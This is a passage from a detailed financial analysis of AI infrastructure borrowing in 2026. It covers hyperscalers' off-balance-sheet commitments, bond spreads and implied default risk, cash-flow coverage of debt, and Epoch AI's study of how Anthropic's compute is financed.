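An off-balance-sheet commitment is a binding promise to pay later that a company does not yet record as debt. Meta has committed to pay rent to its Hyperion venture with Blue Owl and has guaranteed the venture part of the buildings' value at the end of the lease. If Meta guaranteed $20 billion, for example, and the buildings turned out to be worth $12 billion, it would owe the venture $8 billion.

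Meta does not record a lease as a liability until it can use the building. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found from Meta's filings that the company has also recorded nothing for the guarantee, because it considers a payment unlikely. Both treatments follow the accounting rules, and Meta discloses the commitments in the notes to its accounts. But a lender who looks only at Meta's recorded debt will overlook payments that Meta may have to make for many years.

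The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $3 trillion of commitments in mid-2026. Over $1 trillion was for leases that had not begun. The rest was guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods.

Cape Fear Advisors tried to rebuild the total from the seven companies' own filings and got $3.18 trillion:

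- $1.14 trillion of leases yet to start, including $329 billion at Microsoft;
- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, including $707 billion at Alphabet and $279 billion at Nvidia;
- $115 billion of guarantees and similar backing for other companies, counted at the most they could cost.

Guarantees make up only about 4% of the $3 trillion. Most of it is what the companies expect to pay for their own buildings, chips and electricity, and some has little to do with AI, since Alphabet's $707 billion also covers content. But guarantees are growing quickly. In August Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion at one campus in Ohio if the tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying. The mid-2026 figures don't include that promise, which would nearly double the total for guarantees.

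The $3 trillion is also larger than the equivalent debt would be, because it adds up future payments without discounting them. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the Fed's total. At an interest rate of 6%, those payments are worth about $11.5 billion today. A company that borrowed that amount and repaid it in equal yearly installments over 20 years would make the same payments, but its accounts would initially show $11.5 billion of debt. The Fed warns that the commitments and recorded debt are "not directly comparable".

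### Why the trillions cannot be added to bond sales

In July the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt", eight times as much as four years earlier. Much of this consists of agreements to buy chips and servers or to lease data centers, as Ma explains, though *Concerns grow over AI giants' hidden debts* (Chivers, 2026) called it simply debt. Moody's put off-balance-sheet deals at $1.2 trillion, of which more than $820 billion was for data centers still under construction. The Fed's total is much higher than either, partly because it includes Nvidia and Broadcom, which have large contracts with their own suppliers.

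Even the total for recorded debt depends on how debt is defined. Nikkei compared its $1.65 trillion with $1.35 trillion on the five companies' books. Yet Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in November that the recorded debt of the Fed's seven companies would pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Those seven include Nikkei's five, so Nikkei must be using a broader definition of debt, which may include leases that have already begun.

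The Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion combines recorded debt with commitments. It includes bonds and loans already issued, leases, purchase agreements, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The estimate covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The Bank called the total their potential exposure, and it is not a forecast of losses.

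Adding 2026 bond sales to the $4 trillion would count many of the same bonds twice, because that figure already includes the hyperscalers' own bonds. Nikkei's figure excludes recorded debt, but adding bond sales to it can still count the same data center twice. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of bonds to build a data center, and a hyperscaler agrees to pay $18 billion in rent over the life of the lease. Adding AI debt to commitments would then give $28 billion, although the data center cost $10 billion and the developer will use the rent to repay the bonds.

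The totals also cover different periods. Bond sales measure the money investors handed over in one year. The commitments have built up over several years and fall due over decades, and some of the guarantees may never cost anything. A fund manager deciding how many bonds to buy needs the year's sales, while a lender judging whether Meta can meet its commitments also needs to know about the rent.

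### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasts of AI borrowing in 2027 have included $740 billion and $1.2 trillion. The two differ in scope, so they are not low and high estimates of the same total.

In July analysts expected the hyperscalers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend $777 billion on capital expenditures in 2026 and $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to data in Chief Investment Officer. Borrowing of $1.2 trillion would exceed what these companies were expected to spend in 2027, so a forecast that high makes sense only if it includes many other borrowers or debt that replaces older debt. Even $740 billion would be more than two thirds of their spending that year. The $305 billion of bonds that the Bank of England expected from hyperscalers in 2026 was roughly 40% of their expected spending for 2026.

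Estimates of spending also depend on which companies are included. In the July forecasts, the five largest companies spend about $3.4 trillion between 2027 and 2029. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, expected a larger set of hyperscalers and neoclouds to spend nearly $4.5 trillion over three years, 金融界 reports.

Including neoclouds raises a forecast of debt by a larger percentage than it raises a forecast of spending, because neoclouds borrow a larger share of what they spend. If the five hyperscalers spent $1.08 trillion and financed 30% of it with debt, they would borrow $324 billion. If neoclouds and developers spent another $300 billion and financed 80% of it with debt, they would borrow $240 billion. Total spending would be 28% higher than for the hyperscalers alone, but total borrowing would be 74% higher.

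## Did bond prices show complacency?

If lenders were as complacent as Richter said, spreads should have stayed narrow while the borrowing grew. They did for most highly rated companies, but hyperscalers' spreads widened well before October, and lenders were charging the weakest AI companies rates so high that they must have expected some of them to default.

### Why a 7% yield is less alarming than it looks

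In early October, Meta had to offer lenders more than 7% when the 10-year Treasury yielded about 5.3%. The US government's borrowing cost therefore made up about three quarters of Meta's, and the spread was roughly 170 basis points. That figure may be too high, because if Meta was selling a 30-year bond, it should be compared with a 30-year Treasury, which normally yields more than a 10-year one. Meta had paid a spread of 98 basis points on its 30-year bonds in October 2025, so lenders had raised their charge for its risk by at most about 70 basis points.

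Late in October, falling Treasury yields made it easy to make the opposite mistake and read steady bond prices as a sign that lenders weren't worried. On October 26, sales of US investment-grade bonds reached $1.76 trillion for the year, an annual record, yet the price of a large fund that holds them rose slightly. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*, attributes this to a drop in the 10-year Treasury yield from 5.31% to 5% in three weeks. A drop of that size can offset a 31-basis-point increase in a company's spread, leaving the price of its bonds unchanged even though lenders have become more worried about the company.

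### From February's eager buyers to July's reluctant ones

Lenders charged very little for risk at the start of the year. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* put investment-grade spreads in the lowest quarter of values on record, and high-yield spreads, at 289 basis points, in the lowest tenth. The firm, which advises large investors, thought spreads were too low for the risks, including the chance that chips and data centers would become obsolete before their owners repaid the debt.

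Investors still placed nearly five dollars of orders for every dollar of hyperscaler bonds in February, according to figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the fund manager Apollo, cited in Ma's *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (2026). Alphabet and Oracle together sold almost $60 billion of debt that month. Morgan Stanley was already forecasting $400 billion of debt for the year from hyperscalers and related infrastructure, about ten times the 2024 total. Buyers could have seen this supply coming, yet they accepted some of the thinnest spreads on record. Richter's description, which he gave eight months later, fits these buyers well.

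By July, the hyperscalers' ratio of orders to bonds on offer had fallen below two. The ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point, so demand had weakened for these companies in particular. Amazon surprised the market with a $25 billion sale early that month. It drew orders for 2.5 times the bonds on offer, down from 3.2 times in March, and Amazon had to pay an extra 18 to 21 basis points on its longest bonds. Bank of America wrote that "investors are pushing back."

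JPMorgan's index of hyperscaler spreads reached 145 basis points in late July, its widest yet, according to the investment firm Farther. In early September the average for the US investment-grade market was 78 basis points, close to its lowest in 25 years, according to Market Index's *Is AI debt making US$1 trillion of bonds behave strangely?* (2026). The hyperscalers were therefore paying about 0.7 percentage points more than the market, even though most of them have better credit ratings than the typical company in it. Some of the gap reflects the length of their bonds, because lenders want a wider spread for 30 years than for five. But lenders who were ignoring the risk would probably not have charged Amazon and Alphabet more than companies with lower ratings.

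The market's average spread could stay low because AI companies made up only about 6% of the market. If 6% of the bonds had a spread of 145 basis points, the other 94% had to average about 74 for the overall average to be 78. Had the hyperscalers' spreads doubled to 290, the overall average would have risen by only about 9 basis points. The low average doesn't prove that investors were complacent about AI, because it mostly reflects the price of lending to banks, drug makers and utilities.

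Lenders were judging borrowers one at a time, and they had doubts about some of those companies too. Market Index cites Bloomberg research that found about $580 billion of US bonds and almost $400 billion of European ones with unusually wide spreads for their ratings. Twenty-five American companies with A ratings were paying more than the benchmark for BBB debt. Some spreads were wide partly because investors had sold older bonds to make room for new ones from hyperscalers. In other cases, lenders were worried about competition from Chinese carmakers or about the damage that AI might do to software companies.

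### SpaceX's bonds and Alphabet's August sale

SpaceX's bonds lost value soon after the company sold them. It raised $25 billion in June, paying interest of up to 6.65%. By early August its 30-year bonds yielded 7.3%, according to Mark (2026), *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record*, a short post on a finance blog. If these are the bonds that pay 6.65%, a bond bought for 100 in June was worth about 92 by then. Rising Treasury yields may account for part of the loss, but SpaceX's spread had also widened, and in mid-July Ma found its debt trading at levels comparable to junk.

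SpaceX's shares had meanwhile dropped below their $135 IPO price and were 45% below their peak. SpaceX's case fits Richter's account better than anything that happened to the older hyperscalers. Lenders had accepted a thin spread from a company whose very high valuation was their main protection, and their bonds lost value when that valuation fell.

Alphabet's sale in August went much better. Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*, reports that only sales by Oracle and Amazon had attracted more orders that year. Orders peaked at $115 billion, but Alphabet had started with a generous offer. It proposed a spread of 155 basis points on its longest bonds, the 40-year ones, and settled at 130. Some investors who wanted the bonds at 155 may have wanted fewer, or none, at 130.

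Alphabet also had to offer investors extra yield to sell its bonds. JPMorgan had estimated in late July that the company could borrow up to $50 billion with a concession of only 10 basis points. It borrowed half that amount, and analysts at the bank BNY called the concession large, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Alphabet's banks told investors that it now planned to borrow in the US market twice a year, which gave buyers reason to think they might get better terms in six months.

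By September, managers with money left to invest preferred to lend it elsewhere. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that drug and insurance companies had recently borrowed for acquisitions with little or no concession. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory said his firm was very selective about hyperscaler debt, partly because so much more was coming and nobody yet knew what the investment would earn.

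Buyers of default protection were growing more nervous too. On October 16 credit default swaps on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta reached record prices, though the records cover a short history because these companies had far less debt to insure before 2025. Swaps on Oracle cost nearly 300 basis points and those on CoreWeave more than 1,100. At the end of the month, *Investors don’t want AI bonds* (Mark, 2026) quoted Moran as saying that the market had begun to notice that "capital isn’t infinite". She thought weaker borrowers' problems had become much more obvious since mid-September.

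### What chance of default does a spread imply?

Dividing a bond's spread by the share of the loan lost in a default gives the break-even chance of default, at which lenders would do no better than with Treasuries:

yearly chance of default ≈ spread ÷ share lost

A fund that lends $100 to each of 100 companies at a spread of 145 basis points earns $145 a year more than it would on Treasuries, before any defaults. If each default costs it $60, about 2.4 defaults a year would wipe out that extra income. The table applies the same calculation to prices from 2026, using the swap market's common assumption that lenders lose 60% in a default.

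| Debt and date | Spread or swap price, in basis points | Break-even chance of default in a year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US investment-grade market, early September | 78 | 1.3% | 6% |
| Alphabet's 40-year bonds, August | 130 | 2.2% | 10% |
| JPMorgan's hyperscaler index, late July | 145 | 2.4% | 11% |
| Oracle swaps, mid-October | About 300 | 5% | 23% |
| CoreWeave bonds due in 2032, mid-October | About 970 | 16% | 59% |
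| CoreWeave swaps, mid-October | 1,100 | 18% | 64% |

The five-year column assumes the same risk each year. A company with an 18.3% annual chance of default has an 81.7% chance of surviving each year and a 36% chance of surviving all five (0.817⁵ ≈ 0.36), so its chance of defaulting within five years is 64%. Ehsan gives the same figure for CoreWeave. The spread on CoreWeave's bonds is an estimate, equal to the 15% yield that Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Who's Really Paying for the AI Boom?* minus 5.3% for Treasuries.

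These percentages are upper bounds on the default rates lenders expected, as long as 60% is about the right loss. Only part of a spread pays lenders for defaults. The rest pays them for owning a bond that may be hard to sell and whose price may fall even without a default. If lenders expected to lose only 40% in a default, a spread of 145 basis points would break even at a default rate of 3.6% a year.

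For the hyperscalers, the remainder must be small. A 2.4% chance of default each year adds up to more than one in five over a decade, and hardly anybody in the market thought Alphabet or Amazon was that likely to go bankrupt. The portfolio managers Reuters interviewed in September were worried about how much the companies were borrowing and how hard it was to predict the next bond sale, and not at all about defaults. In July, JPMorgan's strategists had similarly described the widening as a rational response to accelerating bond sales.

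Issuing more bonds can raise a company's risk of default, because it has more to repay. Still, a spread of 145 basis points seems ample for the default risk of a company like Alphabet. If its true chance of default were 0.5% a year, a lender would need only 30 basis points to break even.

Buyers also bear the risk that a bond's price will fall. A 30-year bond loses about 1.2 points for every 10 basis points that its spread widens. Someone who buys such a bond at a spread of 130 basis points earns 1.3 points a year more than on a Treasury, so a widening of 11 basis points cancels a year of that extra income. Almost 80% of the bonds that hyperscalers had sold since early 2025 were trading at wider spreads in early September than when they were sold, according to Market Index. Most buyers had therefore received too little for this risk, at least up to then.

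The price risk is greater if borrowers don't care how much interest they pay. Bryan Whalen, a portfolio manager whom Thoelcke quotes, said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not seem to care whether the company borrowed at 6%, 7% or 8%. If Whalen is right, Meta's bondholders cannot count on higher yields to slow its borrowing, and more borrowing could lower the price of its older bonds.

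### How lenders responded when share prices fell

The fall in Alphabet's shares on October 29 tested how much lenders relied on share prices. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) reported that the shares had their worst day in over 20 years after disappointing earnings, and that the company lost nearly $500 billion of market value. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that four out of five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained that day, so any change in the terms of AI debt would have had more to do with AI than with the economy.

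The five largest hyperscalers could still borrow in the bond market. Over roughly the next week they sold $67 billion of bonds in five deals, according to Goldman Sachs research described in *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Microsoft sold more than $25 billion of dollar bonds, its first since 2017, less than a day after Goldman had said Microsoft would not need to borrow that quarter. *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) reports, citing a memo by the lead banks, that Alphabet returned on November 2 with a €6 billion sale in seven parts and received more than €17 billion in orders.

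| Measure | Before October 29 | After October 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread of US investment-grade bonds | 78 basis points in early September | About 89 on November 4 |
| Average concession on AI bonds | About 8 basis points since early 2025 | About 18 in early November |
| Orders for each dollar or euro of Alphabet's bonds | 4.6 at the August peak | At least 2.8 on November 2 |

The concession, the extra yield companies offer to sell new bonds, changed the most. Other investment-grade companies were paying a concession of less than 7 basis points in November, so lenders were demanding more from AI borrowers in particular. An 18-basis-point concession on $67 billion of bonds cost the companies only about $120 million a year, but the same rise in yield lowers the price of an existing 30-year bond by about 2.2 points.

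It is hard to say how much of this came from the fall in Alphabet's shares. Companies sold a very large amount of debt in a few days, which would have pushed up concessions anyway. Amazon had already paid as large a concession in July. The two order books are also hard to compare, because one sale was in dollars and the other was much smaller and in euros. Some of the widening in the market's average spread may also have happened before the shares fell.

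Goldman thought the companies were in a hurry partly because some were raising money they would not need until 2027. The bank wrote that the companies knew they might not always be able to sell bonds so easily. If Goldman was right, the borrowers did not expect lenders to stay relaxed for long.

The episode was a mild test of the share-price cushion, because even after losing $500 billion, Alphabet was worth many times its debt. Its lenders were about as safe on October 30 as they had been two days earlier, so they had little reason to sell even if they relied entirely on the share price. The drop in SpaceX's shares over the summer was a harder test, and its bonds fell too. Meta was already turning to its shareholders for money. In late October it planned to sell up to $95 billion of stock, which would reduce the amount it needed to borrow by the same sum.

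A broader fall followed on November 5, after the Democrats' election victory made investors fear stricter rules for AI and data centers. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 5.5% that day, leaving it almost 12% below its October 6 record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). A week later, Alphabet offered bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars for the first time. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) reported early orders worth about US$5 billion, although some came from the banks arranging the sale.

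Investment-grade spreads widened by only 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10% from its peak, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits*, published on November 27. Spreads had been wider than this about three quarters of the time since the 2008 global financial crisis. Concessions on AI bonds were 18 to 20 basis points, about the same as at the start of the month.

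Investors demanded much higher yields from weaker companies. The spread on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk category, had passed 1,000 basis points earlier and was now above 1,200. The gap between these bonds and the rest of the junk market was the widest on record. Many CCC-rated companies have nothing to do with AI, so these figures don't reflect AI debt alone. But they do show that lenders could still become alarmed, though only about borrowers with few financial resources.

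### Which lenders were complacent?

Complacency best describes the investors who bought hyperscaler bonds in the first months of 2026 and SpaceX bonds in June. They had good forecasts of how much the companies would borrow but asked for little in return for lending, and the bonds soon fell below the price they had paid. The investors who lent to CoreWeave at 15% in October were not complacent. They may have misjudged the company, but they charged for a high risk of default.

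It is harder to say whether buyers of hyperscaler bonds in October and November were complacent. They were well paid for the risk of default and had started to demand extra yield because so many new bonds were being issued. Goldman still thought spreads were more likely to widen than to narrow before early December. If it was right, a concession of 18 basis points was a small reward for buying early, since a further widening of 18 basis points would cancel it out.

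Richter's argument was stronger if he meant the bond market as a whole. Spreads outside AI stayed close to their historic lows, and investors who were tired of lending to hyperscalers competed to lend to insurers and drug companies. However, investment-grade bonds lost value relative to Treasuries, which offset most of the extra interest they paid. They returned only 0.1% more than Treasuries over the first ten months of the year, compared with about 0.7% more if spreads had held steady at around 80 basis points.

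Those investors had avoided the surge in AI bonds, but they were still exposed to AI. In July the bank Citi warned that a drop in AI investment, which had accounted for more than half of recent US economic growth, could cause a mild recession. A recession would hurt many companies that have never built a data center. Few large insurers or drug makers would default in a mild one, so a spread of 74 basis points might well cover the losses from defaults, but it would offset little of the loss to an investor who had to sell before the economy recovered.

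## Can the largest cloud companies repay out of their own cash flow?

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could comfortably repay the debt they had taken on by the autumn of 2026, but they could not keep building at the planned pace without borrowing more or issuing new shares. Their accounts therefore give lenders little reason to worry if they expect the borrowing to stop at some point, but more reason if they expect it to continue at the same level every year.

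### Cash in and cash out

The table combines the companies' third-quarter results with their spending plans for the whole year. Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and Amazon's cash flows come from Amazon (2026). Meta's operating cash flow is the sum of $96.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026, from *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), and $36.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, from Meta (2026).

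| | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, year to September | $179.5 billion | $168.3 billion | $133.1 billion |
| Capital expenditure, third quarter | $51.4 billion | $75.9 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | $195–205 billion | About $220 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter | −$42.4 billion in the year to September | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter |
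| Cash and debt in mid-2026 | More cash than debt | More cash than debt | $90.3 billion of cash, $83.7 billion of debt |

The three companies' operations together brought in about $481 billion of cash in a year, roughly $80 billion less than the approximately $560 billion they planned to spend on construction and equipment in 2026. Microsoft turned to the bond market later than the others, after Alphabet's shares had fallen.

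Free cash flow fell quickly at Amazon and Meta. Amazon had free cash flow of $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025. In the year to June 2026 it had an outflow of $7.6 billion, according to Amazon's second-quarter results (2026), and in the year to September 2026 the outflow was more than five times as large. Meta had free cash flow of $43.6 billion in 2025 and almost none in the second quarter of 2026.

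Alphabet's third-quarter cash flow understates how well its business did. Operating income rose 30%, but operating cash flow fell 13%, mainly because $17.4 billion went into working capital, the money tied up in items such as unsold goods and unpaid customer bills. Alphabet has begun to sell complete systems built on its own AI chips, called TPUs, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Without the $17.4 billion put into working capital, Alphabet would have had about $8 billion of free cash flow. That surplus would not have lasted, because its plan for the year requires another $63 billion to $73 billion of spending in the fourth quarter.

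Alphabet also raised four and a half times what it needed to cover the $9.1 billion shortfall, selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the quarter. Much of the year's borrowing has therefore gone into savings that the company can use later to build or to repay its lenders.

### Is the interest the problem?

Suppose the $240 billion that worried Alchemy costs 6% a year. The interest is then:

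$240 billion × 0.06 = $14.4 billion a year

That is 3% of the three companies' combined operating cash flow, and including Microsoft's cash flow would make the share smaller. Richter reported that six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, were expected to spend $800 billion to $900 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. The interest equals less than 2% of that amount, or about six days of spending. If the companies' borrowing costs rose by one percentage point, they would pay only $2.4 billion more a year.

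The companies must also repay the principal. If they repaid the $240 billion in equal yearly installments over 20 years, interest and principal together would total about $21 billion a year, or 4% of their cash from operations.

Meta's results give an idea of how small the interest has been so far. Its interest and other income, after interest expenses, fell from about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $13 million a year later, according to Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). That line also includes other gains and losses, so debt may not explain the whole drop. Still, Meta's savings and other financial income roughly covered the interest on its bonds in a quarter when it spent $34.9 billion on construction and equipment.

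The strain therefore comes from continued building, because interest becomes a real burden only if the companies keep borrowing at the same pace. After five years of borrowing $240 billion a year at 6%, they would owe $1.2 trillion and pay $72 billion a year in interest, which is 15% of their current operating cash flow.

### What a slowdown would free

Optimists reply that the companies can cut their spending whenever they like. If Alphabet, Amazon and Meta halved their planned spending, they would save about $280 billion a year, 19 times the annual interest on $240 billion of debt. Their free cash flow would then be around $200 billion a year, enough to repay all of that debt in about 14 months.

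The largest cloud companies could not quickly halve their spending, because they have already signed contracts for much of what they intend to build. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, up from about $707 billion in the middle of the year, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than five times Alphabet's annual operating cash flow, although some of the commitments are for electricity and video rights. Meta had $237.7 billion of non-cancelable contracts at the end of March, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (Meta, 2026), a note to its accounts. A company that decides to slow its spending may therefore need a few years to do so.

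Customers have made long commitments too. Alphabet has a backlog of $567.7 billion in contracted revenue it has yet to earn, and 华尔街见闻 puts the backlog of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at $578 billion. These contracts will help pay for the equipment if the customers can honor them. Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, so not all of it comes from independent customers.

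Short-lived chips also limit how much a company can save by ending its expansion. According to S&P Global (2026), about 60% of Alphabet's planned 2026 capital expenditure is for servers. That is around $120 billion. After three years of such purchases, Alphabet would own servers that cost $360 billion. Even if it never built another data center, replacing them would cost an average of $60 billion a year if they last six years, or $120 billion a year if they last three.

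Skeptics are also right that current profits don't yet reflect most of this cost. Alphabet recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation in a quarter when it spent $51.4 billion. Depreciation was up 49% from a year earlier and will keep rising. Writing off $120 billion of servers would reduce Alphabet's profit by $20 billion a year if spread over six years, or $40 billion a year if spread over three.

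This should worry shareholders more than lenders. Even if Alphabet had to spend $120 billion a year on replacements, its current operating cash flow would leave about $60 billion for buildings, dividends and debt. Interest at 6% on the roughly $75 billion of bonds it had sold by August comes to $4.5 billion a year.

The companies can also sell shares. Alphabet's $85 billion sale in June would pay the interest on $240 billion of debt for almost six years. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell to about $291 in after-hours trading on October 28. At that price the company was worth about $3.6 trillion, so selling another $85 billion of shares would have diluted existing shareholders by less than 3%. Selling shares is thus a plausible way for Alphabet to repay debt even after a fall in its share price.

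None of the companies was planning to slow its spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could afford its spending and would increase it significantly in 2027. Alphabet had also said that it would spend more that year. Lenders are relying on the companies' option to slow their spending, but the companies have so far shown no wish to do so, and lenders cannot force them to.

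### Has leverage risen too far?

Leverage, or debt relative to yearly earnings, reportedly doubled from 0.9 to 1.8. For a company earning $100 billion a year, debt would rise from $90 billion to $180 billion. At a 6% interest rate, its yearly interest would rise from $5.4 billion to $10.8 billion. It would still earn about nine times what it owed in interest.

The figure of 1.8 probably includes leases or more heavily indebted companies such as Oracle. Meta's second-quarter results (2026) show long-term debt of $83.7 billion, which is only about 0.6 times the company's operating cash flow over the 12 months to September. If Meta stopped building, it could repay all of this debt in less than eight months.

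The speed of the change is a better argument for the skeptics. Meta's long-term debt grew by 42% in the first half of 2026, and its cash net of debt fell from $23 billion to less than $7 billion. If leverage doubled again, to 3.6, interest at 6% would take more than a fifth of earnings, and the companies would look much less like the ones Moody's rated in March. Moody's then rated Alphabet Aa2, two steps below the top rating, and Meta Aa3, three steps below. Both could fall several steps and still be investment grade, but each downgrade could lower the price of bonds investors already own.

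### How safe are the older businesses?

Alphabet earned most of its profit from search, YouTube and other services that existed long before the AI boom. These services had operating income of $39.2 billion in the third quarter, which is more than two and a half times a year's interest on $240 billion. The cloud business added $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the company's other activities lost money.

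Amazon depends more on its cloud business, AWS, which brought in $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion of operating income. Much of that comes from ordinary storage and computing, which companies would keep buying even if AI disappointed them. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. It also buys cloud services from Amazon, so a cut in Meta's spending could reduce Amazon's revenue.

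The older businesses also have problems. Clicks on Google's search ads and its other properties grew 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. Meta took a charge of almost $10 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a New Mexico judge then ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion in a privacy case. Meta plans to appeal. The $25 billion equals almost a fifth of Meta's yearly operating cash flow and exceeds the yearly interest on all the debt that Alchemy questioned.

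These are large bills, but Meta could pay them. Its revenue grew 26% in the quarter, and without the settlement charge its operating income would have been $22.9 billion. Only a lasting decline in advertising could seriously threaten its lenders, and there was no sign of one in the third quarter.

### Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest customers for AI computing, and neither has a long record of steady profits. If either stopped paying, the cloud companies would be left with equipment they had bought partly to serve it.

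Suppose losing these customers halved the profits of AWS and Google Cloud, a deliberately severe assumption. The two businesses would earn about $58 billion less a year. Ignoring tax, the joint operating cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would fall from $481 billion to $423 billion, and interest on $240 billion would still take only 3.4% of it. But the gap between cash flow and planned construction would widen from about $80 billion to nearly $140 billion. The companies would then have good reason to build less, but their contracts would make it hard to cut back quickly.

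Google is also exposed to Anthropic because it owns part of the company and guarantees some of the rent on data centers that Anthropic uses. Alphabet's guarantees and similar backing for other companies' data centers and power equipment totaled $98.5 billion in September. If all of these came due at once and Alphabet recovered nothing, they would cost it more than half a year's operating cash flow. That is very unlikely, but if Anthropic got into financial trouble, some of the guarantees would probably come due just as Google was losing an important cloud customer.

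The stakes in AI companies also distort reported profits. Alphabet recorded a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter, from investments in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter, mostly from its investment in Anthropic. These gains brought in no cash unless the companies sold the shares, which is a reason to judge their ability to pay interest by operating cash flow instead of net income.

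Demand for AI computing is broader than these two customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI developers, though it expects their share could become much larger within a few years. This broader demand is only limited reassurance for lenders, because the hyperscalers use a lot of computing power themselves. Meta may benefit from using chips to improve its ads, for example, but that doesn't provide Amazon or Google with another customer to replace OpenAI.

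### Epoch AI's study of Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examines how outside investors pay for computers that Anthropic could not buy with its own money. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The study uses later disclosures to trace who lent the money and on what terms. It treats the case as a good test of whether investors will lend against revenue that an AI company has yet to earn.

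Nearly $50 billion of debt is financing equipment and data centers for Anthropic. Investors led by the fund manager Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money in stages, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, which the cloud company Fluidstack rents and makes available to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss.

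Lenders to the equipment company could choose among three classes of debt. The classes differ in who is repaid first and in whether they are backed by Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of TPU systems.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

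If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and it then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders have no such promise and are repaid last. They earn 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders to compensate for both disadvantages, so Broadcom's support is worth at most that much. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year.

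Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. Investors had lent to Anthropic when it was much smaller, and its annualized revenue then rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI argues that successful deals will attract more lenders and make later deals cheaper. This assumes that AI developers' revenue keeps growing, that the first borrowers pay on time, and that strong suppliers remain willing to share the risk.

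Anthropic can afford much more now that its revenue has risen. If five years of rent had to repay the full $34.5 billion at 6%, Anthropic would pay about $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly all of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but about 17% of its annualized revenue in May. It would also have to pay for data centers, electricity and staff.

The evidence is strongest on whether a leading developer could raise money in early 2026, when lenders were still eager, and weaker on what followed. A study of one company's completed deals leaves out borrowers whom lenders turned away, and it came out two months before yields and spreads rose in October. The way the deals work also limits how far they can grow. Broadcom and the fund managers Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would require up to $690 billion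 of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share as in that deal, its guarantees could reach about $600 billion.

Such guarantees move the risk from the lenders to the suppliers. Epoch AI's findings therefore support the claim that developers can raise money as long as companies like Google and Broadcom provide guarantees, but they do not show that Google's own bondholders are safer. Google's cash flow makes its debt safe today, and each new guarantee adds an obligation it may have to pay from that cash.

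### How fast revenue must grow

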